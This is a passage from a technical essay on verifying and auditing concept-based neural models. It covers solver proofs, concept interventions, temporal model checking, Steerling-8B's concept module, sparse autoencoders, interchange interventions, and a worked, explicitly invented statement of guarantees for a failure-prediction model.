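A truth table covers only the values 0 and 1. If the layer receives probabilities or a continuous measure of stress, it has infinitely many possible inputs, and the developer needs a proof. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) describes one common procedure. The developer writes the property as a formula and translates each neuron in the network into a formula too. For a ReLU neuron with weighted input y and output h, the formula is h = 0 if y ≤ 0, and h = y if y > 0. She then runs a solver, a program that searches for values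 that satisfy a set of formulas, to look for an input that breaks the property. The solver either finds one or proves that none exists.

Suppose thermal stress s can be any number from 0 to 3, and a trained layer computes degradation as follows:

h₁ = max(0, s − 1.4), h₂ = max(0, s − 1.6), degradation = s − 2h₁ + 2h₂.

Degradation is 0, 1, 1.6 and 2.6 at stress levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, so it rises with stress as it should. To check the whole range, the solver searches for two stress values, s ≤ s′, with more degradation at s than at s′. Each neuron can be on or off for each value, which gives 16 combinations, but only six are possible. Within each combination the layer is linear, so the solver only has to solve linear inequalities.

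In one combination, both neurons are off for s and only h₁ is on for s′. The degradation is s for the first value and 2.8 − s′ for the second, so the property fails if s + s′ is greater than 2.8. The solver could return s = 1.4 and s′ = 1.6, where the degradation falls from 1.4 to 1.2.

Suppose the developer retrains the layer and the weight on h₁ changes from −2 to −0.5. As stress rises, the slope is now 1, then 0.5, then 2.5. None of the six combinations contains a counterexample, so the solver has proved that degradation never falls as stress rises. An architecture that allowed only non-negative weights would have made this check unnecessary, but it would have excluded this layer because the weight on h₁ is still negative.

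Exact proofs become slow because each extra neuron can double the number of combinations to check. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) uses a faster method that computes a range for each neuron. Suppose the developer wants to prove that the original layer predicts a degradation above 1 whenever stress is between 2 and 3. Over that range, h₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.6 and h₂ between 0.4 and 1.4. The lowest prediction these ranges allow is 2 − 2 × 1.6 + 2 × 0.4 = −0.4, so the method cannot prove that the prediction stays above 1, although the true minimum is 1.6.

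The bound is loose because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, which never occur together. If she splits the stress range into four equal parts and bounds each separately, the lowest bound rises to 1.1 and the proof succeeds. Any proof this method produces is valid, but the property may still be true if the method fails to prove it.

### Errors that a proof inherits from the encoder

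Some properties are hard to write as formulas. A driving network should slow down at a stop sign, but nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels. Xie and colleagues therefore train a second network to recognise stop signs and prove that if it detects one, the driving network slows down.

Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 verification tasks on small networks for handwritten digits and German traffic signs. One property they checked was that whenever a specialised network recognised a given class, the main network predicted that class too. The solver proved this for all the traffic-sign networks, which used images of only 16 by 16 pixels. On the digits, it ran out of time on one task and found counterexamples in all the rest. They attribute the many counterexamples to not having trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties.

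A property like this is also true if the specialised network never recognises anything, so whoever writes the property should give examples in which the network does detect the sign. If the specialised network misses 5% of stop signs, the proof covers only the other 95%. Xie and colleagues recommend training the specialised network on different data from the main network, so that the two don't share systematic errors.

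A proof about an inference layer depends on the encoder in the same way. A proof that the layer always raises an alarm when "overheating" is 1 does not guarantee an alarm for an overheating machine that the encoder marks as 0.

An encoder's mistake can even make a safety property look more secure. In an example by Manginas and colleagues, one network detects red lights and cars ahead, while another chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule is to brake if there is a red light or a car in front. If each name below stands for the probability that the networks give it, the probability of satisfying the rule is

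p = brake + accelerate × (1 − red light) × (1 − car in front).

With values of 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, in that order, p = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. Manginas and colleagues bound how far p can fall when the image changes slightly, and they accept the result if p stays above 0.5. They applied the method to two six-layer networks on real driving data.

Suppose there is a red light and no car ahead, but the detector gives the red light a probability of 0. Then p = brake + accelerate = 1, even if the car speeds up. The rule counts as satisfied because the detector missed the red light.

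Bortolotti and colleagues warn that formal verification depends on good concepts. They mention driving models that confuse pedestrians with red lights because both mean the car must stop. A proof that the car stops for anything the model calls a red light would be correct, and it would protect pedestrians too. But if someone later added a rule that ambulances may pass red lights, the model might also let an ambulance keep driving when pedestrians are in its way.

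A developer can combine a proof with a test of the encoder. Suppose she has proved that the layer raises the alarm whenever "overheating" is 1, and the encoder recognised overheating in all of 3,000 independent hot runs. With 95% confidence, the encoder misses overheating in at most about 0.1% of such runs, so the alarm fails in no more than that. She should present this combined claim as a measurement, since the proof covers only the layer. If a property relies on five concepts and the encoder gets each one wrong in 1% of cases, at least one could be wrong in up to 5% of cases.

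Solvers can also return counterexamples that would never occur. When Xie and colleagues checked the digit networks on all possible inputs, many counterexamples looked like random noise. Restricting the check to images that another network could reconstruct well gave counterexamples that looked more like digits. An engineer might similarly want to exclude impossible concept combinations, such as a person who is both bald and wavy-haired. But an encoder can still mark someone as both, so she should first check that hers can't produce the combinations she excludes.

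### Correcting concepts as a test

A developer can use concept interventions to test a mechanism that is too large to analyse. The developer replaces predicted concepts with their true values and checks whether the output changes as the claimed mechanism implies. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a model's response to these interventions an operational test of whether it uses its concepts correctly.

Suppose an author claims that overheating adds 3 to the failure score and each level of stress adds 0.5. On one run, the encoder misses the overheating and gives a stress level of 2 instead of 3. Correcting both should raise the score by 3.5. If it rises by only 1, the claim is false, even if the smaller increase is enough to correct the final prediction.

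If a linear layer receives only the concepts, the developer could calculate this change from the layer's weights. The test is more useful for models with side channels or concept embeddings, where a short formula may not describe everything that affects the output.

Papers usually report only whether accuracy rises as people correct more concepts, which is a weaker result. Espinosa Zarlenga's opaque network, trained without a concept loss, shows why this isn't enough.

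This network's 22 concept units predicted the concepts with a score of only 81%, and its accuracy rose when those units were set to the true values. Training had directly rewarded the network for using corrected values, so the rise in accuracy shows that it can use them, but not what rule it uses to combine them or how much it relies on its other units.

Very high accuracy after corrections can be a sign of a side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model was more accurate with several concepts corrected than the low-leakage model was with all 22 corrected. The paper takes this as evidence that the hybrid probably used information beyond the concepts.

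Correcting the concepts can also raise accuracy when the rule is wrong. If the three training combinations for the faulty thermometer rule are equally common, and the encoder misreads the first thermometer in 10% of cases, the model is about 93% accurate. Correcting the concepts raises this to 100%, but the rule is still wrong when only the second thermometer shows overheating.

Conversely, a correction can lower accuracy even when the rule is right. Suppose neither thermometer shows overheating, but the encoder marks both as showing it. The exclusive-or rule still correctly predicts no fault because the two errors cancel. Correcting only one error makes the rule wrongly predict a fault.

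Replacing a probability with exactly 0 or 1 may also test the layer on values it rarely receives in normal use. Koh and colleagues note that a layer trained on true concept values still receives predicted ones when the model runs. So a layer that passes the test with exact values may behave differently when it receives 0.7.

A stronger test sets concepts to chosen values, including wrong values, intermediate values and combinations missing from the training data. The developer should repeat each change on several inputs and report the largest gap between the observed and claimed effects. If she sets all the concepts to the same values on two inputs and the outputs differ, something other than the concepts affects the output. Interchange interventions, which copy internal values from one input's computation to another's, extend this idea to language models.

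### Properties over time

A forecasting model applies its mechanism repeatedly, so the engineer may want guarantees about whole sequences, such as "a warning always comes before severe stress". Temporal logic is a precise way to write them. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026) defines one version for sequences of yes-or-no concepts. Its operators include "next", "until", "eventually" and "globally" (at every step from now on). The engineer could write "globally, if overheating, then eventually alarm".

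Signal Temporal Logic works with continuous measurements and time limits. *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics* (2025) explains that the logic also gives a robustness score, which measures how strongly a formula holds. If a formula requires the temperature to stay below 90 degrees for the next ten minutes, the score is 6 when the highest reading is 84 and −3 when it is 93.

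Model checking examines every sequence the model can produce, whereas evaluating a formula on recorded runs tests only a sample. Suppose stress has levels from 0 to 3, starts at 0 and changes at each step according to whether the machine is overheating and whether it is vibrating. The model issues a warning at level 2 or above, and the engineer wants the warning to come at least one step before stress reaches level 3.

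Over 30 steps there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible sequences of overheating and vibration. But the next stress level depends only on the current level and the two conditions, so there are just 4 × 4 = 16 cases to check. If none goes directly from level 0 or 1 to level 3, the property holds for forecasts of any length. If the trained mechanism jumped from 1 to 3 when the machine overheats and vibrates at the same time, the checker would return the sequence 0, 1, 3 as a counterexample.

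This is easy because the model carries forward only one variable with four values. De Felice and colleagues allow a concept's next value to depend on its whole history. If it depends on the last five stress levels, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 histories and 4,096 cases to check. If the model carries forward continuous values or unnamed vectors, there are infinitely many states, so the checker has to work with ranges rather than individual states.

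If the mechanism is probabilistic, the engineer has to decide how much risk to accept. If a forbidden jump has at most a 0.1% chance of happening at each step, it has at most a 3% chance of happening at least once in 30 steps. These results describe the model's forecasts, not the machine itself. If the variable called "thermal stress" stops matching the machine's thermal stress after ten steps, a proof about step 20 gives her no guarantee about the real stress.

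It is unclear whether anyone has model-checked a trained concept-based forecaster. De Felice and colleagues say that alignment would make model checking possible, but they don't report doing it. Suitable models are starting to appear. *ConceptTS* (2026) introduces a concept bottleneck for forecasting several series at once, but the model combines concept probabilities with learned vectors, so a checker couldn't simply list its states.

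So far, this field has used temporal logic to define concepts rather than to prove what a mechanism does. *Guided by Stars* (2025) uses Signal Temporal Logic for concept-based classification of time series. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) cites work in which the formulas themselves are the concepts. This gives a concept such as "the temperature stays above 90 degrees for five minutes" an exact definition, which helps with variable alignment, but proving that a forecaster's mechanism always satisfies a formula is a separate task.

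## Alignment claims for large language models

A large language model writes text by scoring every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It computes these scores from vectors with thousands of unnamed entries. A developer who wants named variables can build them into the model before training, or search a trained model for internal quantities that behave like human concepts.

Sun and colleagues (2025) built concepts into language models on a small scale, using ChatGPT to define concepts for classifying reviews and news stories, such as sport and business for news. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call such concept sets far too narrow for a general language model and present a model with 33,732 named concepts. They work for Guide Labs, which developed the model, and all the results in their paper are the company's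 own.

### Inside Steerling-8B

The model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion parameters. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, which start out masked and which it fills in one at a time. For each position, the main network computes a vector h, and a concept module then splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

Each named concept has a learned vector and an activation between 0 and 1, and k̂ is the sum of these vectors weighted by their activations. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum over about 101,000 unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual ε is what remains of h. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position. A linear layer turns each part into a contribution to a token's score, and the three contributions add up to that score.

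Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, a post on the company's website, describes the module as forcing every prediction through human-interpretable concepts. That is inaccurate because information can also reach the prediction through two side channels, the unnamed concepts and the residual. Madsen and colleagues tried training without the residual, but the model was noticeably less capable, so they kept it.

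### Where the concept labels come from

Guide Labs used models rather than people to label its training text. It had a language model write about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages, grouped similar tags into clusters and had the language model name each cluster. Discarding incoherent clusters and merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts, and the company then added a short list for tone and other attributes. It trained a smaller model to assign the concepts to passages and used it to label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages. A language-model judge gave the smaller model's labels an average relevance of 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.50 for the labels used to train it.

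The company also ran a small study in which nine participants saw the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. In 55% of responses, they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found them incoherent. Eight participants then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts. On a five-point scale, the machine-written names averaged 3.98, names written by other participants 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less. This is reasonable evidence that the names suit the labelled passages, but it isn't evidence of variable alignment, because the participants judged the labels and not Steerling-8B's variables.

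### What the design guarantees

The residual is defined as ε = h − k̂ − û, so the three parts always add up to h, even if the concepts are meaningless. Suppose a token's score of 4 consists of 2 from the named concepts, 1.5 from the unnamed ones and 0.5 from the residual. Replacing all the concept vectors in the trained model with random ones might change the named part to 7 and the unnamed part to −1. The residual would then become −2, so the parts would still add up to exactly 4 and the model would write the same text.

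As in smaller models with a residual path, the design also guarantees the effect of editing a named concept, as long as û and ε stay fixed. If the software recalculates ε after the edit, the new residual cancels the edit completely, so anyone who claims this guarantee has to say what stays fixed.

Both guarantees cover only the last step, from concepts to token scores. If the model adds two numbers, it does so in the main network, before the concept module receives h, so the linear layer doesn't show how the addition is done. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and describe their claim as a targeted guarantee rather than one about every part of the network.

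Madsen and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness from semantic faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if it correctly describes what a variable does to the output. It is semantically faithful if the variable's name describes what it encodes and the explained part makes up enough of the prediction. The exact breakdown of the prediction helps only with causal faithfulness. Their example of concept leakage is a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. To limit leakage, they fed labelled concept values into the model early in training, but phased this out before training ended. None of the four interpretability measures they track would detect leakage in the named activations.

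### What Guide Labs measured

The first measure, concept contribution, is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts rather than the residual. Steerling-8B reached 0.876 after the second stage of its training. The measure counts both named and unnamed concepts, so a model that made no use of its named concepts could reach the same figure. It also adds the absolute values of the contributions. If the named part is 10, the unnamed part −10 and the residual 2, the concept contribution is 20/22, or 91%, although the two concept parts cancel and the residual accounts for the whole score.

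The second measure, concept loss, penalises errors in predicting which concepts a passage contains. Steerling-8B's was 0.002. The loss is an average over all 33,732 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given passage. In a test on held-out text, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8/33,732, would also have a loss of about 0.002, so the published figure doesn't establish that the model recognises its concepts. Precision and recall for each concept would be much more informative.

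For the third measure, a language-model judge compared each concept's name with the tokens its vector favours most, and gave an average score of 3.77 out of 5. This tests a concept's effect on the output, but not which passages activate it. The remaining measure checks for linear overlap between the named and unnamed parts, so it can miss information they share non-linearly.

Madsen and colleagues also tested steering, which means adding a concept's vector to a model's hidden states to make the model write about that concept. A judge scored the text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality.

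| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the concept in the prompt, first training stage | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, first training stage | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after training the model to respond to it | 1.25 | 1.06 |

After the first stage, about a third of the concepts never activated, no matter how strongly the researchers added the concept vectors. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of such additions during training. The exact breakdown already included these vectors, but that did not make the concepts usable as controls.

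On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. De Felice and colleagues cite it as matching the performance of language models trained on 2 to 16 times more data. Madsen and colleagues make the weaker claim that it comes within about 10% of models trained with 2 to 16 times more computing power.

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), also claims that the model can trace any token it generates to its training data. Madsen and colleagues say the system retrieves training passages that resemble the output, but they do not claim that these passages caused it.

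### An outside test

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether steering could correct medical errors made by Steerling-8B. They gave the model 400 short patient cases and checked whether it recognised those that needed urgent action. Among the cases written by a physician, it missed 85 of 132 hazards. The researchers then changed the activations of 20 concepts associated with each type of hazard. Their best setting corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made the model miss 25 of the 47 hazards it had caught. Changing random concepts corrected 26 misses and introduced 29 new ones, which was not significantly different (p = 0.84).

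This result counts against steering as a way to correct errors, but it is weak evidence about whether the concepts are named correctly. Basu and colleagues chose the 20 concepts by their statistical association with correct answers, not by their names. They also set activations directly, whereas Guide Labs adds vectors to earlier layers and trained the model to respond to them.

### Features found by sparse autoencoders

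Most language models have no concept module, so researchers have to look for concepts in the finished network. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each internal vector h as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features. In a typical version, training minimises

‖h − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ,

where dᵢ is a direction of length 1 and aᵢ ≥ 0 is its weight. The first term rewards an accurate copy of h. The second keeps most weights at zero, so that each vector uses only a few features. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a name. Published examples include a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

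The second term can produce features that don't match their names. Suppose a model stores "hot" as the vector (1, 0) and "vibrating" as (0, 1), so a machine that is both has the vector (1, 1). With one feature for each concept, representing this machine takes weights that add up to 2. A third feature in the direction of (1, 1) reproduces the vector with a single weight of √2 ≈ 1.41. Training therefore favours adding a "hot and vibrating" feature, and the "hot" feature then stays at zero for machines that are both. A researcher who looked only at the "hot" feature's strongest examples would see only hot machines and might never notice the ones it leaves out.

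The features can also depend on chance. Madsen and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that autoencoders trained from different random starting points learned different features. Random baselines also did as well as fully trained autoencoders on tests of finding concepts and editing the model's behaviour. A good score on those tests is therefore not enough to support a feature's name, though the result doesn't make every feature meaningless. A researcher who claims that a feature matches a concept should show that it reappears from other random starting points and does better than a random baseline.

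Basu and colleagues trained an autoencoder on another language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and found 3,695 features associated with hazardous cases. Fixing the 20 most relevant features at the levels typical of correct detections changed none of the model's hazard judgements. However, they trained the autoencoder on only the 400 cases, about 63,000 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about autoencoders trained on much more text.

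### Swapping a value between two sums

A stronger test is to propose an algorithm and check whether the network follows it. Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c. A researcher thinks it first computes a + b, holds that value in one internal quantity, Z, and then adds c.

She runs the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and on (4, 7, 9), which gives 20. Then she runs it on (1, 2, 3) again but replaces Z with its value from the second run. This is an interchange intervention. If she is right, the new value of Z is 4 + 7 = 11, and the network should output 11 + 3 = 14. Other algorithms predict other outputs:

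| First step of the algorithm | Value from the second run | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 11 | 11 + 3 = 14 |
| b + c | 16 | 1 + 16 = 17 |
| a + c | 13 | 2 + 13 = 15 |

She needs many pairs of inputs, because some don't distinguish the algorithms. With (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), all three algorithms predict 12. If the network's output matches her algorithm's after every possible swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that changing a value in the algorithm has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network. Three digits have 1,000 possible inputs, so a computer can check all one million ordered pairs, but for a language model she can test only a sample.

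### When the map is too flexible

Real networks rarely store a value such as a sum in one place, so the researcher usually needs an alignment map, a function that translates the network's internal values into the algorithm's variables and back. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that the test becomes too easy to pass if the researcher may use any map, including non-linear ones.

A network that never computes a + b illustrates the problem. Suppose it turns three input digits into a single number, 100a + 10b + c, and looks up the answer in a memorised table. The input (1, 2, 3) becomes 123 and (4, 7, 9) becomes 479. The researcher uses a map that splits this number into its digits and treats the first two as the place where the network stores a + b. Replacing the first two digits of 123 with those of 479 gives 473, for which the table gives 14, just as her algorithm predicts. Her algorithm's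 predictions are correct for all million pairs of inputs.

It also works for the other two algorithms. Swapping the last two digits gives 179 and an output of 17, and swapping the first and last gives 429 and an output of 15. All three algorithms pass perfectly, although the network uses none of them.

Splitting a number into digits is a non-linear operation. If the researcher is limited to linear maps, she can only rescale or shift the single number, so a swap transfers the whole input and the output is 20. All three algorithms then fail, as they should. But this restriction isn't a complete solution, because if the network held the three digits in separate units before looking up the answer, a linear map could swap two of them and the test would pass again.

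An unrestricted map can itself perform the computation that an author attributes to the model, just as an unrestricted translation function between a variable and a concept can. An author who reports a successful test should therefore state which maps were allowed and show that rival algorithms fail under the same rules. It also helps to run the test on an untrained network, which should not pass.

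### Do explanations found afterwards carry any guarantee?

De Felice and colleagues object that each explanation method is a second model with no guarantee of matching the first, and they apply this objection to these methods too. They add that users still have to connect the explanation to their own concepts, and nothing ensures that a connection exists. They accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, expose accidental patterns in the data and help find candidate concepts.

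In support, they cite impossibility theorems by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024). The theorems concern feature attribution methods, which score each input's effect on the output, including methods whose scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline input. The two thermometers show how this requirement can cause trouble. Let the fault score be x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which is 1 if exactly one thermometer shows overheating and 0 otherwise, and let the baseline be no overheating. When both show overheating, the fault score is 0, the same as the baseline, so the attributions must add up to 0. But setting either thermometer to 0 raises the fault score by 1, so attributions that add up to 0 cannot report both effects correctly.

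Building concepts into a model doesn't avoid this problem. Steerling-8B scores its input tokens with Integrated Gradients, a method that has this property. Madsen and colleagues define input attribution as the effect of removing a token, but their method would give both readings in the thermometer example a score of zero.

The theorems don't cover interchange interventions, which assign no scores to inputs. The objection about a second model applies to a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, but it doesn't fully apply to an interchange intervention, which runs the original network with one value changed. A researcher who fixes the map in advance and tries every pair of inputs has proved how the network responds to those swaps. Another algorithm might pass the same test, but the result is still stronger than many claims about models with built-in concepts, which rely on a loss term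 to justify the variable names.

Finding information in a model is much weaker evidence of alignment than changing that information and observing the effect. Basu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Qwen's internal vectors, and it ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98% of the time. The model reported only 65 of the 144 hazards. Their conclusion that the model has near-perfect knowledge it fails to act on is too strong. A physician wrote 132 of the hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a classifier that recognised only the source of a case would score 83% on the same measure.

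They also pushed the model's hidden states in the direction that separated detected hazards from missed ones. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 misses and lost 4 of 65 correct detections. This is evidence that the direction affects the model's decisions, which the classifier alone couldn't establish. But at a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 misses while a random direction corrected 7, so a convincing claim also needs a random control at the highest strength.

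### Evidence for audits

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, argue that auditors of AI systems need causal evidence from inside the model. They say that training a model to behave well can improve its outputs without making its reasoning safe, and that developers can manipulate some popular explanation methods to hide decisions based on sensitive attributes. They propose that models keep permanent records linking decisions to internal components, and that certifiers repeat standard interventions on each new version. Insurers and buyers could use the same evidence. In one example, an auditor checks that the components that detect bias respond properly for different demographic groups.

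They offer no experiment showing that such an audit would work, and they acknowledge serious obstacles. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, the analysis takes a lot of expert time and doesn't yet scale to the largest models, and several explanations may fit the same behaviour. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a persuasive account gives an auditor false confidence.

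Another objection is that auditors can get causal evidence without looking inside the model. To test for discrimination, an auditor can change only the applicant's gender in thousands of applications and compare the decisions. This tests what usually matters legally and requires no theory of the model's components. Internal evidence is more useful when the dangerous behaviour is rare or depends on a trigger that the auditor can't guess, because a sample of ordinary inputs is unlikely to reveal it.

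Finding a fault also doesn't guarantee that anyone can fix it. Basu and colleagues point out that European and American rules for high-risk systems expect people to notice a model's errors, and argue that the rules assume people can then correct them. In their tests, even the best internal method left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. An audit should therefore test the proposed correction separately, including how many correct decisions it turns into errors.

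As the three-digit example shows, a developer who chooses the algorithm and the map after seeing the results can make a lookup table pass as a calculation. The auditor should specify both beforehand, along with the test cases and the rival explanations that must fail.

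## A worked statement of guarantees for a new model

A statement of guarantees has to specify the variable or rule it covers, the intended user and the strength of the claim. Published ratings and claims often leave out at least one of these.

### How existing methods score

De Felice and colleagues rate families of methods for time series on three properties: alignment of instantaneous concepts, alignment of dynamic concepts and alignment of mechanisms. These are some of their ratings:

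| Family | Instantaneous concepts | Dynamic concepts | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for the importance of each input | × | × | × |
| Prototype networks | × | × | × |
| Linear dynamics on learned vectors | × | × | ~ |
| Physics-informed networks | ~ | ~ | ✓ |
| Symbolic regression | ~ | ~ | ✓ |

The caption defines the columns but not the marks. A tick presumably means that the family has the property, and a cross that it doesn't. For physics-informed networks and symbolic regression, the tilde seems to mean that the family has the property if the inputs are already the quantities the expert reasons with. For linear dynamics it must mean something else, perhaps that the rule is simple but acts on numbers that have no meaning.

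The tick for physics-informed networks is right only for designs that build the physical law into the architecture. The standard form instead adds a penalty to the training loss when a prediction breaks the law. De Felice and colleagues themselves class such penalties as soft constraints, which don't guarantee that the law holds, so the two designs need separate rows.

An author also can't assume that a new model merits its family's rating. Prototype networks get three crosses because they usually measure similarity in a learned, unlabelled space, but the prototype model by Colamonaco and colleagues attaches concept labels to each example.

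### A guarantee in a published paper

Yin (2026), in *Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3*, makes an explicit claim about a model that sorts 18,000 stars of varying brightness into six classes, using data from the Gaia space telescope. The model uses 12 named quantities, such as the period of the variation, its amplitude and the star's colour. One table compares three kinds of classifier and marks which have an "architectural guarantee", which a note defines as a decision pathway provably confined to the named concepts.

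The definition is good because a reader can check it against the architecture. In the main model, the 12 quantities are the input, so there is no encoder that could get them wrong. This model was 94.4% accurate, while two methods based on decision trees reached 99.8%. Yin describes the gap of 5.4 percentage points as the accuracy given up for the guarantee.

That conclusion doesn't follow. The tree-based methods received only the same 12 quantities, so their outputs also depend only on named concepts, and by the paper's definition they have the guarantee too. Yin objects that a forest of decision trees can combine its inputs through unnamed interactions, but so can the two hidden layers of the main model. An ordinary network with the same inputs but layers twice as wide, which the paper describes as having no bottleneck, scored 95.8%. The gap mostly reflects how well trees and small neural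 networks suit these data.

The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the 12 values measure what their names describe. One of them, "period significance", measures how certain the period is. For three of the six classes, the catalogue lacks the number needed to calculate it, so the dataset uses the constant 5.0. A model can learn that 5.0 indicates one of those three classes, even though the constant is unrelated to the star's period. Another concept, the fraction of the period a star spends getting brighter, is zero for every star.

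Yin also trained a version on 2,500 stars that predicts the concepts with an encoder. The table gives it the same tick for an architectural guarantee, and it was 92.9% accurate. How well it learned the concepts varied enormously:

| Concept | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Colour | 0.97 |
| Average brightness | 0.94 |
| Period | 0.83 |
| Amplitude | 0.67 |
| Second-to-first harmonic ratio (shape of the brightness curve) | 0.41 |
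| Phase difference between the harmonics | 0.04 |
| Fraction of the period spent brightening | below 0 |

The top three results are less impressive than they look because the encoder received the colour, the average brightness and the logarithm of the period as inputs, although Yin writes that it learned these concepts from the brightness curves alone. Amplitude is the best result among the concepts the encoder had to infer. The last two units barely match the concepts they are named after. In an intervention test, replacing every predicted concept with its true value restored only 73.7% of the lost accuracy, and Yin concludes that the learned concepts diverge from the physical values.

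The paper reports these figures, so a reader can use it to write an accurate statement of guarantees. The output is guaranteed to depend only on 12 units. Each unit's agreement with its concept is a separate claim based on measurement, and no such claim is warranted for the last two concepts.

### An invented failure model

The following model is an illustration, and all its results are invented. It predicts equipment failure from the last 24 hours of temperature readings, x, in four steps:

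1. A network trained on engineers' labels outputs overheating as 0 or 1. The critical temperature depends on the machine's load, so a single threshold would not work.
2. Another network estimates thermal stress, s, on a scale from 0 to 3.
3. Each hourly forecast step replaces s with min(3, s + max(0, g(s))), where g is a small network.
4. The model computes a failure score and converts it to a risk with the logistic function σ:

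score = 2 × overheating + 0.8 × stress + r(x) − 3.

A network computes the residual r(x) from the raw temperatures, and its last step limits r(x) to values between −0.5 and 0.5. The software stores the logarithms of the weights 2 and 0.8, so neither weight can become negative in training. An alarm sounds when the risk exceeds 50%, which happens when the score is above 0.

The intended users are the plant's maintenance engineers. Barbiero and colleagues take the properties of a user's mental models as given, but the builders of a real model have to write them down. The second column lists them for each claim.

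| Variable or mechanism | Engineers' definition or constraint | Strength of claim | Assumptions | Test and invented result | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating | 1 if the machine is too hot for its load, otherwise 0 | Measured | New runs resemble the test runs | On machines not used in training, 3 misses in 600 hot runs and 6 false positives in 600 cool runs | New labels showing misses in clearly more than 1.3% of hot runs |
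| Thermal stress 24 hours ahead | The grade an engineer would give at inspection | Measured | New runs resemble the test runs; no repair in between | Within half a grade in 352 of 400 inspections, but in only 28 of the 40 severe cases | Clearly lower agreement in new inspections |
| Thermal stress 25 to 72 hours ahead | The same grade | Encouraged in training | None | The training loss penalises errors up to 72 hours ahead; no accuracy test | Training code without this penalty |
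| Forecast stress never falls | Heat damage is irreversible | Guaranteed by the architecture | The software follows the formula | Proof; no fall in a million random updates | One update that lowers stress |
| Risk never falls when stress rises and overheating and x stay the same | More stress never makes failure less likely | Guaranteed by the architecture | The software follows the formula | Proof; no fall in a million random edits | One such edit that lowers the risk |
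| The residual changes the score by at most 0.5 | A limit on what the two concepts leave out | Guaranteed by the architecture | The software follows the formula | Proof; largest change in 5,000 runs was 0.47 | One run with a larger change |
| The stress value carries no information except stress | No hidden information in a named value | Not claimed | – | No leakage test | – |
| The two concepts fully explain the risk | Equal concepts always give equal risk | Not claimed | – | False, because of the residual | – |

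The 1.3% in the first row is the highest miss rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with 3 misses in 600 independent runs. The row gives misses and false positives separately because missing a hot machine is usually the more serious error. The second row gives severe stress separately because agreement there is only 70%, compared with 88% overall, and an engineer planning a shutdown needs the figure for severe stress.

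No row relies on the theorem that training data can determine the concepts and the rule, because that theorem requires the concepts to determine the label, but machines with the same overheating and stress sometimes fail and sometimes don't.

Listing the two unclaimed properties is as useful to a reader as listing the rest. Without the seventh row, an engineer might assume that the test of the stress grade also covered leakage.

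### Replacing "interpretable by design"

If a paper said of this model, "Our model is interpretable by design," no observation would clearly refute the claim, because evidence against one meaning would leave others open. The claim could mean that the output depends only on named concepts, which is false here. It could also mean that the names are correct, which has to be measured, or that the risk rises with stress, which is proved.

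The same authors could write this instead:

- For fixed temperature readings and a fixed overheating value, raising the stress value never lowers the predicted risk. This follows from the architecture.
- The overheating variable agreed with engineers' labels in 597 of 600 hot runs and 594 of 600 cool runs, on machines not used in training.
- Stress forecasts for 24 hours ahead were within half a grade of the inspection result in 88% of cases, and in 70% of severe cases.
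- The raw readings can also change the failure score directly, by at most 0.5. The named concepts therefore do not fully explain a prediction.

This statement is longer, but a sceptical reader can see from each item what to look for. De Felice and colleagues ask authors to say how they ensure each alignment, and the statement does this. It also makes clear which results would still hold after retraining. The rule about stress holds for any weights that training produces, but the agreement figures apply only to the version the authors tested, so they would need new tests.

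### What the residual path changes

Suppose two machines are not overheating. The first has a stress of 2 and a residual of −0.5, so its score is 1.6 − 0.5 − 3 = −1.9 and its risk is 13%. The second has a stress of 1 and a residual of 0.5, so its score is −1.7 and its risk is 15%. The more stressed machine has the lower risk, but the guarantee about stress is still true because it covers only edits to a single machine's stress value.

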